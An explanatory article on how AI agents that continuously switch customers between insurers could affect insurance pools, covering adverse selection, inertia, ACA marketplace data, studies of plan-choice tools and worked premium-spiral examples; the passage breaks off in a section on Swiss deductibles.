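# AI agents that switch insurers continuously, and the stability of insurance pools

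## How insurance pools work and why it matters that customers stay

Insurance replaces a large, uncertain loss with a small, certain payment. Customers pay premiums, and the insurer pays the claims of those who suffer a loss. The people whose premiums together cover the group's claims form a *risk pool*. For example, the homeowners on a street might all pay into one fund, which buys a family a new roof if theirs burns. Many customers renew their insurance every year without looking at the alternatives, and some insurers' finances partly depend on this. A *switching agent* is software that monitors a customer's contracts and the market, and moves the customer when a better offer appears. It might find that a rival's home cover costs $80 less and have the new policy in place by that evening. Human brokers do similar work, usually for a commission.

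### From uncertain losses to a premium

Suppose 1,000 households each face a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss next year. No one can predict which households will have a loss, but an insurer can expect about ten losses, totaling $200,000, or $200 per household. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of their number is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or a little over three, so a year with seven or thirteen losses is ordinary, and the cost per household can easily be $140 or $260. With 100,000 households, the cost stays within about $13 of $200 in 19 years out of 20. An insurer with that many customers can charge $200, plus something for administration and profit, and be fairly sure of paying every claim.

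A bigger pool has more predictable costs, but not necessarily lower premiums. The American Academy of Actuaries points out that a large pool with many unhealthy members can still have above-average premiums. A small share of people account for a large share of medical spending, so a modest change in who belongs to a pool can change its average cost substantially.

A premium has to match the average claims of the people in the pool because most of it goes toward paying claims. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) describes how this works in a competitive market. An insurer that charges less than average cost loses money, and one that charges more loses its customers to a cheaper rival, so the price settles at the average cost of the people who buy at that price. Unlike a shoemaker's costs, an insurer's costs depend on who buys, which in turn depends on the price.

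An example from Einav and Finkelstein shows how some people can lose their cover when others leave the pool. Of every 100 people, ten have expected claims of 20 and would pay up to 30 for cover; sixty have expected claims of 5 and would pay up to 20; thirty have expected claims of 4 and would pay up to 7.5. Total expected claims are 620, so the premium is 6.2 and everyone buys. If the sixty leave, the remaining forty have expected claims of 320, or 8 each, which is more than the thirty will pay. The thirty drop their cover, although it was worth more to them than it cost to provide, and the premium for the last ten rises to 20, even though nobody's health has changed. Einav and Finkelstein use the example to illustrate a rule that lets insurers price men and women separately, but the arithmetic is the same if the sixty leave because switching agents found them a plan of their own at 5, which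 saves each of them 1.2.

*Adverse selection* is the tendency of people with higher expected claims to buy insurance, or to buy more of it, more often than others offered the same price. Someone with a knee operation coming up picks the generous health plan, while a colleague who hasn't seen a doctor in years picks the cheapest or goes without. This can lead to *unravelling*, in which low-risk customers leave a plan, its premium rises, the next-lowest risks leave, and so on. In an office health plan, for example, a marathon runner might leave when the premium reaches $300 a month, and a colleague with mild asthma might leave when it then rises to $340. Einav and Finkelstein note that such a spiral can start when an insurer sets each year's price from last year's average cost, a fairly common practice in health insurance. As a real case, they cite Cutler and Reber's 1998 study of a plan for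 Harvard University employees.

Many pools never unravel, though. If people differ little in risk, or will pay well over their expected claims to avoid losses, even the healthiest will pay the average price and stay. Einav and Finkelstein also report that researchers have found adverse selection in some insurance markets but not in others, and that in some the people most eager to buy insurance are cheaper to cover. Any claim that switching breaks up pools therefore has to be about a particular market and based on that market's data.

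### Staying and leaving

*Inertia* is the tendency to keep a contract although a better one is available, whatever the cause. A household shows inertia if it keeps the broadband package it bought in 2019 when the same company now sells a faster one for less, whether out of laziness, fear of a botched installation or not having noticed. Economists usually measure inertia as a *switching cost*, the gain, expressed in money, that a customer must expect before moving. A driver who ignores a saving of $100 but moves for $300 has a switching cost between $100 and $300. This figure combines the effects of forgetfulness, hassle and doubt, and is not a sum that anyone actually pays. Software that does the paperwork would presumably reduce the hassle more than the doubt.

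Some people stay because they checked and already have the best deal, and some move for reasons unrelated to price. *Churn* is the movement of customers between insurers, or in and out of insurance. It includes a worker who buys her own health cover for four months between jobs. A *minimum term* is a period during which a customer can't leave a contract, or must pay a fee to leave, as in a two-year phone contract with an exit charge. It keeps people in place even if they have no inertia.

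In the example of the hundred people, the pool holds together if the sixty don't notice a saving of 1.2 or don't bother to pursue it. By staying, they pay for part of the sick members' cover. Nobody designed that arrangement, and it lasts only until they start acting on the saving.

### Three kinds of market

When a customer leaves an insurance pool, the effect on those who stay depends on how closely each premium matches the customer's own risk and on how long the contract runs.

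Much of health insurance is subject to *community rating*, a legal requirement that people pay the same premium whatever their health, sometimes with adjustments for factors such as age. Two 45-year-old neighbours, one with diabetes and one without, pay the same for the same plan. Healthy customers therefore pay more than their expected claims and sick ones pay less, so each healthy person who leaves takes away money that was covering other people's claims. The rule also gives insurers a reason for *cream-skimming*, the practice of attracting customers who will cost less than they bring in and avoiding the rest. A plan might offer a gym membership but list few cancer specialists. *Risk adjustment* counters this through payments, from other insurers or the state, that compensate plans for enrolling people with higher predicted costs. If one insurer enrols a town's young cyclists and another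 enrols its dialysis patients, the first pays the second.

Motor insurers price each driver individually, using factors such as age, car, address and driving record. To the extent that these prices match risk, a careful driver who leaves takes away a low premium and equally low expected claims, so the remaining drivers' average expected claims hardly change relative to what they pay. Some adverse selection can remain because drivers know things about themselves that insurers can't see. Inertia here mostly affects who pays the insurer's margin. *Price walking* means raising the premiums of renewing customers above what equivalent new customers would pay. For example, a driver in her fifth year with one company might pay $700, while a newcomer with the same car and record pays $550. Loyal customers help pay for the discounts that attract new customers. Constant switching could end this practice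 without sending any pool into a spiral.

Life insurance and annuities can run for decades. An annuity is a contract in which a customer hands over a sum of money and the insurer pays an income in return, often for life. Long contracts can protect people against *reclassification risk*, the risk that their premiums will rise because their health or another risk factor has worsened. Someone who buys life cover one year at a time and has a heart attack at 40 may have to pay several times as much for the next policy. A long-term policy can avoid this jump by *front-loading*, which means charging more than current expected claims early in the contract so that later premiums can stay low. A 30-year-old might pay $40 a month when expected claims are $15 a month, and still pay $40 at 60, when expected claims are far higher. Such a policy depends on healthy customers keeping it. If they leave at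 45 for a cheaper offer, the insurer is left with the sick customers, whose premiums it can't raise. With annuities, the insurer also invests customers' money for years ahead. If the contract lets customers cash in early and many do so at once, the insurer may have to sell those investments at a bad price.

### How an ACA marketplace works

Much of the evidence on switching comes from the marketplaces that the US Affordable Care Act (ACA) created for people who buy their own health insurance. Insurers there may not turn anyone down or charge more for an existing illness. People can buy plans only during an annual enrolment period, or after an event such as losing other cover or having a baby, according to *Frequently Asked Questions about the ACA's Health Insurance Marketplace* (2026) from KFF, a health policy research organisation. Plans come in "metal" tiers. The insurer pays roughly 60%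 of the average member's medical costs in bronze plans, 70% in silver, and more in gold and platinum. Each insurer must pool all its individual-market customers in a state when it sets prices, which spreads the costs of the sick across every tier. Subsidies depend on the customer's income and on the premium of the second-cheapest silver plan in the area, known as the benchmark. Risk adjustment then moves money from insurers with healthier members to those with sicker ones. Insurers owed $11.2 billion in these transfers for 2025, including those for small employers' plans, according to *Insurers owe $11.2B in 2025 ACA risk-adjustment charges* in the trade publication Becker's.

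Subsidized customers can end up paying more for the same plan even when its price stays the same, because the subsidy depends on the price of the benchmark plan. KFF's *Explaining Health Care Reform* (2026) works through the case of a person who earns $39,900 and must contribute 8.66% of it, or $3,455. If the benchmark plan costs $6,000 a year, the subsidy is the remaining $2,545, and she can spend it on a plan in any of the four tiers. Suppose she takes the benchmark plan, and the next year cheaper rivals bring the benchmark down to $5,400 while her income and required share stay the same. Her subsidy falls to $1,945. If she keeps her old plan, still at $6,000, she now pays $4,055, which is $600 more than the year before.

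A large minority of customers keep what they have. CMS, the federal agency that oversees the marketplaces, counted 23.1 million sign-ups for 2026 in its *Health Insurance Exchanges 2026 Open Enrollment Report*. Of those, 10.7 million were returning customers who made an active choice and 3.6 million were new customers. The marketplaces renewed the other 8.8 million automatically, generally into the same plan or another from the same insurer. Some of the 8.8 million were surely in the right plan already, so the figure is only an upper limit on how many people were renewed automatically because of inertia. Automatic renewals fell by 19% from the year before and active returns rose by 15%, in a year when premiums jumped. Part of the fall may reflect a federal drive against improper enrolments, which removed people who would otherwise have come back.

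### Why energy belongs in the comparison

Household energy suppliers, like annuity insurers, commit money on the assumption that customers will stay, although they don't pay claims or rely on healthy customers to pay for sick ones. A supplier that promises a fixed price for a year may buy much of the gas or power in advance. Suppose it buys for 10,000 homes at $600 each, the wholesale price then falls by a quarter, and 3,000 homes leave for cheaper tariffs. The supplier resells their energy at $450 a home and loses $450,000, or about $64 for each remaining customer. The loss comes from the timing of their departure, regardless of how healthy or careful they are. Community-rated health pools are instead harmed by which customers leave, and annuity insurers are exposed to both problems.

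### Three meanings of instability

People use "instability" for at least three outcomes: a plan disappears, premiums swing from year to year, or an insurer can't pay its claims. An argument about switching may be right about one and wrong about the others, and recent events in the ACA marketplaces show how easily people confuse them.

Temporary extra subsidies expired at the end of 2025, and many healthier people left. KFF found that enrolment in the whole individual market fell from 25.2 million in June 2025 to 20.5 million a year later. Cohen (2026) estimated in *2026 Individual Market Risk Pool Considerations*, an analysis for the actuarial firm Wakely, that the average risk of those in the pool rose by 6.3% between 2025 and 2026. After several fairly flat years, premiums rose by a median of 20% for 2026, and insurers proposed a further median increase of 15% for 2027, according to McGough,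 Ortaliza and colleagues (2026) in *How Much and Why ACA Marketplace Premiums Are Going Up in 2027*. Yet insurers attributed only about four percentage points of the 2026 increase, or about a fifth of it, to the sicker pool, as reported in KFF's *In Preliminary Rate Filings, ACA Marketplace Insurers Largely Propose Double-Digit Premium Increase* (2026). Rising medical costs contributed more, so a jump in premiums is weak evidence that a pool is failing. The people who left also did so because their own cover had become too expensive, not because they had found a better plan.

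Insurers also withdrew plans. Cigna decided to leave the individual market in all 11 states where it took part, so more than 350,000 customers need another plan for 2027. Ortaliza, Lo and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracking Insurer Participation Changes in the ACA Marketplaces in 2027* that Cigna saw little room to grow there and chose to concentrate on other business; it had not failed. By the end of July, seven insurers had announced plans to leave some or all of their marketplaces, and five had announced plans to enter new ones.

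These outcomes can occur separately. A generous plan can unravel while its insurer profits from its other plans. Price competition can drive an insurer out of a state and leave its former customers with lower premiums. An insurer can also fail in a healthy market because it set its premiums too low while trying to win customers who compare every offer. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Strategies to Achieve Market Stability in the Individual Health Insurance Market* (2025) lists three requirements for a stable market: enough members to make claims predictable, a balance of healthy and sick members, and dependable rules. It does not list loyalty to a particular insurer. So if switching harms a health pool, it probably does so by changing which people are insured together or who has cover at all.

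Inertia costs individuals money, but studies disagree about whether people would be better off with less of it. Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky studied California's marketplace and estimated that premiums would fall if everyone chose afresh each year, mainly because insurers could no longer take advantage of customers who don't shop around; NBER's *Buyer Inertia and the Cost of Health Insurance* (2021) summarises their work. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied the employees of one large firm and reached the opposite conclusion about welfare: better individual choices would worsen adverse selection and leave people worse off on balance. Both studies used models based on human customers' choices to estimate the effects of less inertia. Switching agents could reduce inertia in practice, but it is an open question whether their users would recover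 the money that staying costs them or damage the pool they share.

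## What a switching agent does and how far such agents have come

The more of the work of switching an agent takes over, the more inertia it can remove. A person who wants to change insurers has to find the old policy, guess what they will need in the coming year, collect and compare quotes, cancel one contract and sign another. Many people rarely do this, and they accept the first decent offer when they do. The agent repeats the same steps continuously.

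### The agent's loop

Suppose a driver pays $100 a month for motor cover and has seven months left on her policy. The agent first reads the contract and records the premium, the end date, a $50 cancellation fee and a $500 deductible, which is the part of any claim she pays herself. It then predicts what she will need. That depends mainly on whether she will have an accident, and the agent might estimate the chance at 5% a year from her record and mileage. Needs are much harder to predict for health cover, because the best plan depends on next year's prescriptions and appointments, and on whether her doctors belong to the plan's network.

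Then the agent collects quotes. In the standard economic account of search, a shopper keeps asking for quotes until the likely saving from one more is worth less than the effort of getting it. Suppose insurers' prices for this driver are spread evenly between $900 and $1,300 a year. The lowest of n quotes then averages 900 + 400/(n + 1) dollars, which is $1,100 for one quote, $1,033 for two, $1,000 for three and $980 for four. The nth quote lowers the expected price by 400/(n(n + 1)) dollars. If she values the effort of getting a quote at $15, she should stop after the fourth, which saves $20, because a fifth would save only $13. An agent that can get a quote for ten cents should continue to the 62nd, if there are that many insurers, and can expect to find a price of about $906, which is $74 less than she would expect to find alone. This calculation takes the spread of prices as given, but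 insurers would have reason to set their prices differently if most customers searched this way.

Say the best offer is $76 a month, with a deductible of $1,000. The agent now has to work out the gain from moving:

gain = T × (p₀ − p₁) − D − F

Here T is the number of months left, p₀ and p₁ are the old and new monthly premiums, D is the expected cost of the weaker cover, and F is the exit fee. The lower premium saves 7 × $24, or $168. The higher deductible costs her an extra $500 if she has an accident in those seven months, and with a 5% chance of an accident per year, the expected cost is about $15. After the $50 fee, she gains $103. With two months left, switching would lose her about $6, so the agent should wait for the policy to end.

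Even a positive gain isn't always enough reason to switch. If the new policy also has an exit fee, switching today makes it more expensive to take a better offer next month. A well-designed agent would therefore switch only when the gain exceeds some margin above zero, with a larger margin where fees are high or prices are volatile, so it can check the market every day and still move its user only once a year.

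Finally, the agent acts within the authority the user has given it. She might allow it to move her whenever the net gain exceeds $75, but never to a deductible above $1,000 or to an insurer with a poor record on complaints. If an offer meets these conditions, the agent buys the new policy, confirms that it has started, cancels the old one and files the new contract, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

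### How it differs from a reminder

The Zebra, a US comparison site for motor and home insurance, already offers price tracking that continually compares rates and alerts customers when they could save. But an alert addresses only one cause of inertia, not knowing about a better offer. The customer still has to read the terms, fill in the form and cancel the old policy, and can ignore the alert as easily as the renewal letter. A switching agent that has its user's permission doesn't need her to do any of this.

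An agent can also use far more information than a comparison site's form asks for. With access to a customer's email, bank account and medical records, it might see a referral to a cardiologist in October and choose a more generous health plan in November. Under community rating, the insurer can't raise her premium because of the referral, so the agent's choice adds to adverse selection. A person can do this without an agent, but has to realise that the referral matters for the choice of plan and work out by how much.

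Many users may also switch at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 50,000 customers, each with an independent 2% chance of leaving in any month. About 1,000 leave each month, and the number is within about 60 of that in 19 months out of 20. Now suppose 15,000 of the customers use the same agent with the same default threshold. They may all stay for a year, then leave by the thousands in a week when a rival cuts its price enough. The average rate of departure may be no higher than before, but the insurer can no longer plan around it. Individual pricing would reduce the effect because drivers get different quotes and cross the threshold at different times, whereas under community rating a rival's price cut reaches many customers' thresholds at once.

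Firms and other contributors to a review of AI for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, raised the same worry, that similar models would lead consumers to similar decisions. Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the FCA, led the review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026). It also reports contributors' views on "hyper-switching", in which agents move customers between products automatically and fast. They expected stronger competition in insurance, thinner margins on traditional products, and more bundles and loyalty schemes as firms tried to keep customers and their agents. Their concern about stability was mainly for banks. If agents can move savings instantly, a bank is less able to rely on its deposits to fund loans, and borrowers may pay more. On insurance, the review suggests only that continuous movement of money could "in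 theory" change pricing, products or services. These are the expectations of people in the industry, and nobody has yet measured hyper-switching in an insurance market.

### How much agents were doing by late 2026

Mills describes five levels of autonomy, adapted from a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, and names each after the role left to the human. These levels fit the driver's case closely.

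| Human's role | What the software does for the driver |
|---|---|
| Operator | Explains her policy when she asks |
| Collaborator | Compares offers with her as she refines what she wants |
| Consultant | Draws up a plan for switching and asks for her preferences |
| Approver | Prepares the application for her to sign off |
| Observer | Switches her within limits set in advance and keeps a log |

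Only software at the last two levels is a switching agent in the full sense, and most of what people used in 2026 was at lower levels. In April that year, the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults for the review. Among those who had shopped for, taken out or switched home insurance in the previous twelve months, 8% had used AI to help. The share was also 8% for vehicle insurance, and in each case that is fewer than 160 people. It was 21% for current accounts and 34% for investments, so home and vehicle insurance were among the products for which people used AI least. Comparison sites may already make those purchases easy enough. People who used AI for their finances mostly wanted information or suggestions.

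Yonder found that 36% of adults would use an AI that only made recommendations, 30% would use one that acted but asked permission each time, and 20% would use one that acted alone within preset goals. Only 13% would give AI tools real-time access to their financial information, which a switching agent would need to monitor their contracts. What people say about a product they haven't tried is a poor guide to whether they will use it, and these figures could change quickly in either direction. Who the early users are may matter more to insurance pools than how many there are. People who already used AI for their finances tended to be younger, employed and better paid than those who didn't. If the same people are the first to let an agent manage their health insurance, the first to switch will probably be healthier than average.

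Channels for selling insurance through AI chat have opened quickly in the United States. In February 2026 Insurify, an online insurance marketplace, launched an app inside ChatGPT. Customers could compare prices in the chat but finished the purchase on Insurify's site, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurify Starts App With ChatGPT to Allow Consumers to Shop for Insurance* (2026). The prices were only estimates at first because of concerns about the privacy and security of personal data, one of the founders said in Insurance Journal's *Insurify's Founders Discuss Evolution of Insurance Shopping With AI* (2026). Insurify has since added real-time personalized quotes to the chat. In August the insurer Plymouth Rock went further with a plugin that lets homeowners bind a quote (commit the insurer to the cover) without speaking to a human seller, according to *Plymouth Rock's ChatGPT quoting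 plugin puts the agent channel on notice* (Recamara, 2026).

Customers still have to start the conversation with these apps. By the autumn some firms were preparing for software that contacts them on its own. The home insurer Kin adopted WebMCP, a standard that lets websites offer their functions directly to AI agents. This allowed ChatGPT to fetch quotes for homeowners, according to *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents* (Recamara, 2026). By early December The Zebra and Insurify had opened their marketplaces to customers' personal agents, according to *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (PYMNTS, 2026). Buddy was letting agents collect quotes, bind cover and pay, though only in early access, and the insurer Lemonade was preparing to support personal agents.

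Insurify had already enforced its conditions for access in September, when it blocked Muse, a personal agent made by Meta. *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that Muse was collecting prices from Insurify's platform and listing them without the accompanying limits, deductibles, discounts, eligibility rules and disclosures. Insurify's spokesperson told Hemenway that the same standard applied to any agent, and the company offered to work with Meta on a version that met it. The complaint has merit, since two policies with a $76 premium are different products if one has a $1,000 deductible and the other a $5,000 deductible. A marketplace also has a commercial reason to object when another company's software shows its quotes elsewhere.

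Nearly all of these channels sell motor and home insurance. Insurers price these policies individually, so constant switching is least likely to harm the pool. There has so far been much less of this activity in community-rated health cover.

### What still holds agents back

An agent that works across the whole market needs arrangements that mostly don't exist yet, and the most basic of these is access to data. Each provider describes its products in its own format, and Mills notes that there is no universal catalogue that software can read. Customers' records are just as scattered. In the UK, open banking rules let other firms access some bank data with the customer's consent, and a planned extension called open finance would cover more sectors. Until then, an agent might find the driver cheaper car insurance but be unable to see that her bank account already includes breakdown cover.

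When an agent applies for a policy, the insurer also needs to know which person it acts for and that it isn't an impostor. The UK has no registry of companies that operate agents, and payment firms and makers of business software are developing separate identity systems that don't work together.

The insurer also has to know what the agent is allowed to do. Existing consent rules are mostly designed for a customer who is present and clicks to approve, and payment rules are also designed for a human approver. An agent, however, might act three weeks after the customer gave her instructions, so the insurer would have to check that the mandate is still in force and covers the purchase. Mills found no standard way for UK consumers to delegate such authority across different financial products.

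Liability may be the hardest of these problems, because it affects how firms treat all the others. Suppose an agent moves a family to a cheaper home policy that excludes flooding, and their home then floods. The family, the agent's maker and the new insurer could each argue that someone else should pay. Mills expects that a firm that can't tell who would bear such a loss will ask the customer to confirm each step herself, whatever she has authorised in advance. This precaution would be reasonable, but it would bring back much of the hassle that keeps people with their current insurer.

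In the United States, a switching agent may need a licence. States generally require one to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance, and each state defines these terms in its own law. *Insurance Conversations with a Robot*, a note by the law firm Husch Blackwell, quotes Arizona's definitions, under which advising a buyer on the terms of a particular contract counts as negotiating only if the adviser also sells insurance or obtains it for buyers. The firm tried out a chatbot, which recommended cover and named insurers to approach. A chatbot that stops there might fall outside the definition of negotiating, but one that also buys the policy looks much more like a broker. If courts and regulators read the definitions this way, the legal burden increases when a comparison tool becomes a switching agent.

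Senator Warner's office (2026) has outlined a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would guarantee agents secure access to certain large online platforms and create a federal registry of trusted agents. Agents would have to act in the user's best interest and show websites valid authorisation. An insurer's own website may not count as a large platform, in which case insurers could keep deciding which agents to admit.

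### Whose agent it is

In the loop, the agent tries to maximise its user's gain, but how often it recommends a move can also depend on who pays for it. Insurers pay The Zebra a commission when a customer buys a policy, according to the company's *The Zearcher*. An agent funded this way earns more when its users switch more often, so its maker would be tempted to set the threshold for switching too low. An insurer that builds its own assistant has the opposite incentive. Allstate, a large American insurer, plans a personal agentic assistant for its customers, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*. It could be excellent at explaining a policy or filing a claim, but Allstate would have little reason to let it recommend a competitor. The spread of AI assistants could therefore raise or lower churn, depending on which kind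 people use.

An agent can also steer customers by leaving insurers out. Mills points out that many links between AI platforms and financial firms rest on individual deals, so an agent may seem to search the whole market while covering only the companies its maker has connected. A customer might notice that a well-known insurer is missing from a comparison site's list, but the gap is much harder to spot when an agent gives its answer in conversation or simply acts on it. An independent agent that the customer chooses and controls avoids some of these conflicts and could filter out a firm's attempts at manipulation. However, it also depends most on the data, identity and liability arrangements that are still missing, so the agents with the best access may have the least reason to be neutral.

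An honest agent can still make mistakes. Current models sometimes misread a policy term or give different answers to similar questions, and frequent switching makes a costly error more likely. If an agent overlooks an important exclusion in 1% of the policies it buys, a customer who switches once in five years has a 1% chance of getting such a policy. A customer who switches four times a year buys twenty policies over the same period and has an 18% chance of getting at least one. The user's mandate should therefore limit how often the agent may switch her policy, as well as set the minimum it must save.

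### Trials of algorithmic plan advice

Researchers were testing software that recommends insurance plans well before today's agents existed. Much of that work concerns Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, whose members can choose among private plans. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale ran a randomized trial of software that helped people choose a Medicare drug plan. Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2020) cite the trial in *Managing Intelligence* as part of the evidence that people were unwilling to engage with such tools, even when the tool was the default. Such advice helps only people who are willing to use it, and some of them would probably have shopped around anyway. A switching agent needs the user's attention only once, at setup, so it could reach people who would never open a recommendation.

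Gruber and colleagues studied what happened when the advice went to professionals instead. They used records from a large private exchange where retirees chose Medicare Advantage plans, which replace the standard public cover with a private insurer's. The exchange randomly assigned callers to about 800 brokers, who advised them by phone. In 2015, before the brokers had full AI support, the average customer chose a plan that cost $1,260 more than the cheapest suitable one, counting premiums and expected out-of-pocket costs. The brokers and their customers gave a dollar of premiums six to seven times as much weight as a dollar of expected out-of-pocket costs.

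By 2017 the exchange had built a tool from the company Picwell into the brokers' software to predict each customer's total costs under every plan. Premiums and out-of-pocket costs now carried almost equal weight in plan choices, and Gruber and colleagues estimated that choices improved by $278 on average. Calls became about a fifth shorter. The weakest brokers improved most, and with the tool they gave better recommendations than the best brokers had given without it. The tool had no information on how wide a choice of doctors each plan offered, but brokers gave that as much weight as before. An agent working without a broker would have to get that information elsewhere.

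The $278 estimate is less certain than the random assignment of callers might suggest, because all the brokers got the tool. The estimate therefore depends on a comparison of 2015 with 2017 and on a model that adjusts for changes in the plans on offer. All four authors owned stakes in Picwell. Even if the estimate is correct, the gain is small compared with the $1,260 that customers had been losing. Today's models can do far more than a cost calculator from 2017, but the study is still useful because it followed real customers after they had chosen.

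In those later records, good advice is associated with less switching. Customers who enrolled in a plan that the tool hadn't recommended were more than twice as likely to change plans the following year as those who took a recommended one. Firmer evidence comes from the random assignment of customers to brokers. Customers assigned to a broker whose recommendations scored one standard deviation higher were seven percentage points less likely to switch the next year, a drop almost as large as the overall switching rate. Some churn evidently comes from people correcting a bad choice, and an agent that chose well the first time would remove it. The brokers on the exchange did not switch customers for every small change in price, and an agent that did would add a different kind of churn.

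As the tool improved choices, sicker customers moved more sharply towards generous plans and healthier ones towards cheaper plans with less cover. Each customer had followed sound advice about their own costs, but their combined choices left the generous plans with a more expensive group to insure. Gruber and colleagues concluded that adverse selection could get worse if everyone in the market had such a tool.

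## How better choices can break up a pool

A health plan can lose its cheapest customers without anyone making a mistake. It is enough that everyone pays the same premium and that customers, or their agents, compare it with what the cover is worth to them. Call the premium P, the value of the cover to a particular customer v, and that customer's switching cost k. The customer leaves when

P − v > k

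The insurer then resets the premium to the average expected claims of the people who stayed. The comparison repeats until nobody still in the plan has a gap between P and v larger than k.

### A top-up policy with three groups of customers

Suppose everyone has a basic plan that pays 60% of medical costs, and an insurer sells a top-up policy that pays the other 40%. Its customers fall into three groups of equal size. Each customer values the top-up at their expected claims plus the $300 they would pay to avoid the uncertainty.

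| Group | Expected medical costs | Expected claims on the top-up | Value of the top-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthiest | $1,000 | $400 | $700 |
| Middle | $3,000 | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Sickest | $5,000 | $2,000 | $2,300 |

If everyone buys, the premium is $1,200. That is $500 more than the cover is worth to the healthiest customers, but with a switching cost of $600 they stay, and so does everyone else. With a switching cost of $300, the healthiest leave and the premium rises to $1,600. The middle group stays, because the premium is only $100 more than the cover is worth to them. If the switching cost is below $100, they leave too. Only the sickest remain, paying $2,000, even though every customer valued the cover at more than it cost to provide.

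The pool shrinks in sudden steps as switching gets easier. Lowering the switching cost from $450 to $150 causes no customers to leave, but lowering it from $110 to $90 causes half of the remaining customers to leave. Knowing how much inertia an agent removes is therefore little help in predicting its effect on a pool, unless we also know how close each group is to leaving.

Ignoring the hassle of switching, the collapse of the pool makes each of the healthiest customers $500 better off, because they no longer overpay. Each middle customer loses $300 and each of the sickest loses $800. The net loss is $600 for every three people, which equals the $300 of protection that the healthiest and middle customers each gave up by leaving. The middle customers were right to leave at a premium of $1,600, but they end up worse off than when everyone was in the pool. An agent can't prevent this loss by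 keeping its user in the pool, because one customer hardly affects the premium.

The insurer can lose money too if it sets each year's premium from the previous year's claims. In the first year, the healthiest leave while the premium is still $1,200. For each pair of remaining customers, one from the middle group and one from the sickest, the insurer collects $2,400 and expects to pay $3,200. In the second year it charges $1,600, the middle group leaves, and it loses $400 on each of the sickest. The premium doesn't cover expected claims until the third year, and the insurer may well have withdrawn the policy by then.

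### When only some customers have agents

Now suppose people without an agent have a switching cost of $600, and an agent brings it close to zero. If only the middle group and the sickest have agents, no one leaves, because the policy is a good deal for them at $1,200. If only the healthiest have agents, all of them leave and the premium rises to $1,600. The middle customers now overpay by $100, but they stay because switching would cost them $600, so the spiral stops. Everyone without an agent pays $400 more than before for the same cover.

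It doesn't take agents for all of the healthiest to produce this result. If a share a of them leaves, the premium becomes

P = (3,600 − 400a) / (3 − a)

When a quarter of the healthiest customers leave, the premium settles at about $1,273, and the rest stay because they overpay by only about $573. When a third leave, the premium is $1,300 and the rest overpay by $600. Beyond that point, the rest leave too, even without agents. In this example, the whole healthiest group therefore leaves once slightly more than one in nine of all customers has an agent, provided those customers are all among the healthiest.

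Spreading agents evenly across the groups doesn't protect the pool either. If 40% of each group have them, all of the healthiest customers still leave, which raises the premium to $1,600. The middle group's agents then move their customers out, and the premium ends up at $1,700. Middle customers without agents do worst relative to the value of their cover, paying $200 more than it is worth to them.

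Real customers differ by degrees, so a real pool would probably have less abrupt tipping points than these. But the first people to use agents will probably be healthier than average, so a community-rated pool could lose many of the members who cost least to insure while most of its customers still renew by habit.

### Inertia at a large employer

How much this matters in practice depends on how large switching costs are and how premiums respond. Handel estimated both for a large American firm, using six years of health plan choices and medical claims for about 8,000 employees. Midway through that period, the firm replaced most of its plans and required everyone to make an active choice, so that year's choices showed what employees preferred without a default. In the following years, each employee's earlier choice became the default again, while premiums changed a good deal.

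Without such a break, it is hard to tell inertia from satisfaction, since an employee who keeps the same plan for five years may just like it. To separate the two, Handel compared new recruits from two successive years, with about 1,500 in each group and almost identical demographics. Between the two years, comprehensive cover became $2,000 more expensive relative to the alternatives. Recruits who arrived after the increase had to choose at the new prices and were much less likely to take comprehensive cover. Many of those who had arrived a year earlier already had it and kept it. If they had stayed because they preferred it, the two groups' choices should have been much more alike.

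Inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year. Handel simulated a policy that cut this by three-quarters, to about $500. When premiums were held fixed, the policy made employees better off because more of them moved to plans that suited them. But when each plan's premium was based on its average costs in the previous year, healthier employees left comprehensive cover, its premium rose, and very few people still chose it. Welfare, the total benefit people get from their cover minus its cost, fell by 7.7% of the average premium, or more than $100 per family per year. This doubled the existing loss from adverse selection. Halving inertia or removing it gave similar results.

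Inertia was so useful at this firm partly because of the plans' starting prices. Premiums were fairly close together in the year of the forced choice, and many healthy employees therefore picked comprehensive cover. Inertia kept them there as the gap widened, and that mix of employees kept the cover affordable. If the gap had been wide from the start, inertia would have preserved a split between the plans that was already bad.

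The unravelling is a prediction from a model of the firm's employees, and nobody has observed the firm with their inertia cut to a quarter of its former level. Handel doesn't recommend keeping people uninformed. Where competition is imperfect, active customers may push insurers to offer better prices and quality, a benefit the simulation doesn't include.

### Deductibles in Switzerland and the Netherlands

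The employer's comprehensive plans unravelled in the simulation because each plan's premium followed its own members' costs. Swiss law links the premiums of different plans, so better choices have a different effect there. *Little Learning, Large Inertia* (Liu and Zou, 2026) studies the basic insurance that every Swiss resident must buy. All insurers offer the same benefits, and adults choose one of six deductibles between 300 and 2,500 Swiss francs (CHF). Above the deductible, they pay 10% of their costs, up to a further CHF 700. The premium falls by at most 70 centimes for each extra franc of deductible, and insurers almost always give the full discount.

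Under these rules the four deductibles in the middle are poor choices. If someone expects to spend more than her deductible, raising it by a franc saves her 70 centimes in premium but adds at least 90 centimes to her medical bills, so the lowest deductible is best. If she expects to spend less than her deductible, raising it saves 70 centimes and costs nothing, so the highest is best. The lowest and highest deductibles cost the same when annual medical spending is about CHF 2,000. Someone who spends nothing wastes CHF 1,540 a year by having the lowest deductible.

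Liu and Zou matched about 45,000 newcomers, who had to make an active choice, with existing customers of the same sex, age group and canton and in similar health. In 2019, 25% of the existing customers had one of the four poor deductibles, compared with 11% of the newcomers. Existing customers could have saved an average of CHF 386 a year, and newcomers CHF 260. Newcomers are mostly recent immigrants, so some of the difference may reflect who migrates. Still, the amount newcomers could have saved suggests that forcing people to choose would achieve only part of the possible savings. Choosing for people might save more, since at most about a tenth of customers switched in a year even when they had a lot to gain.

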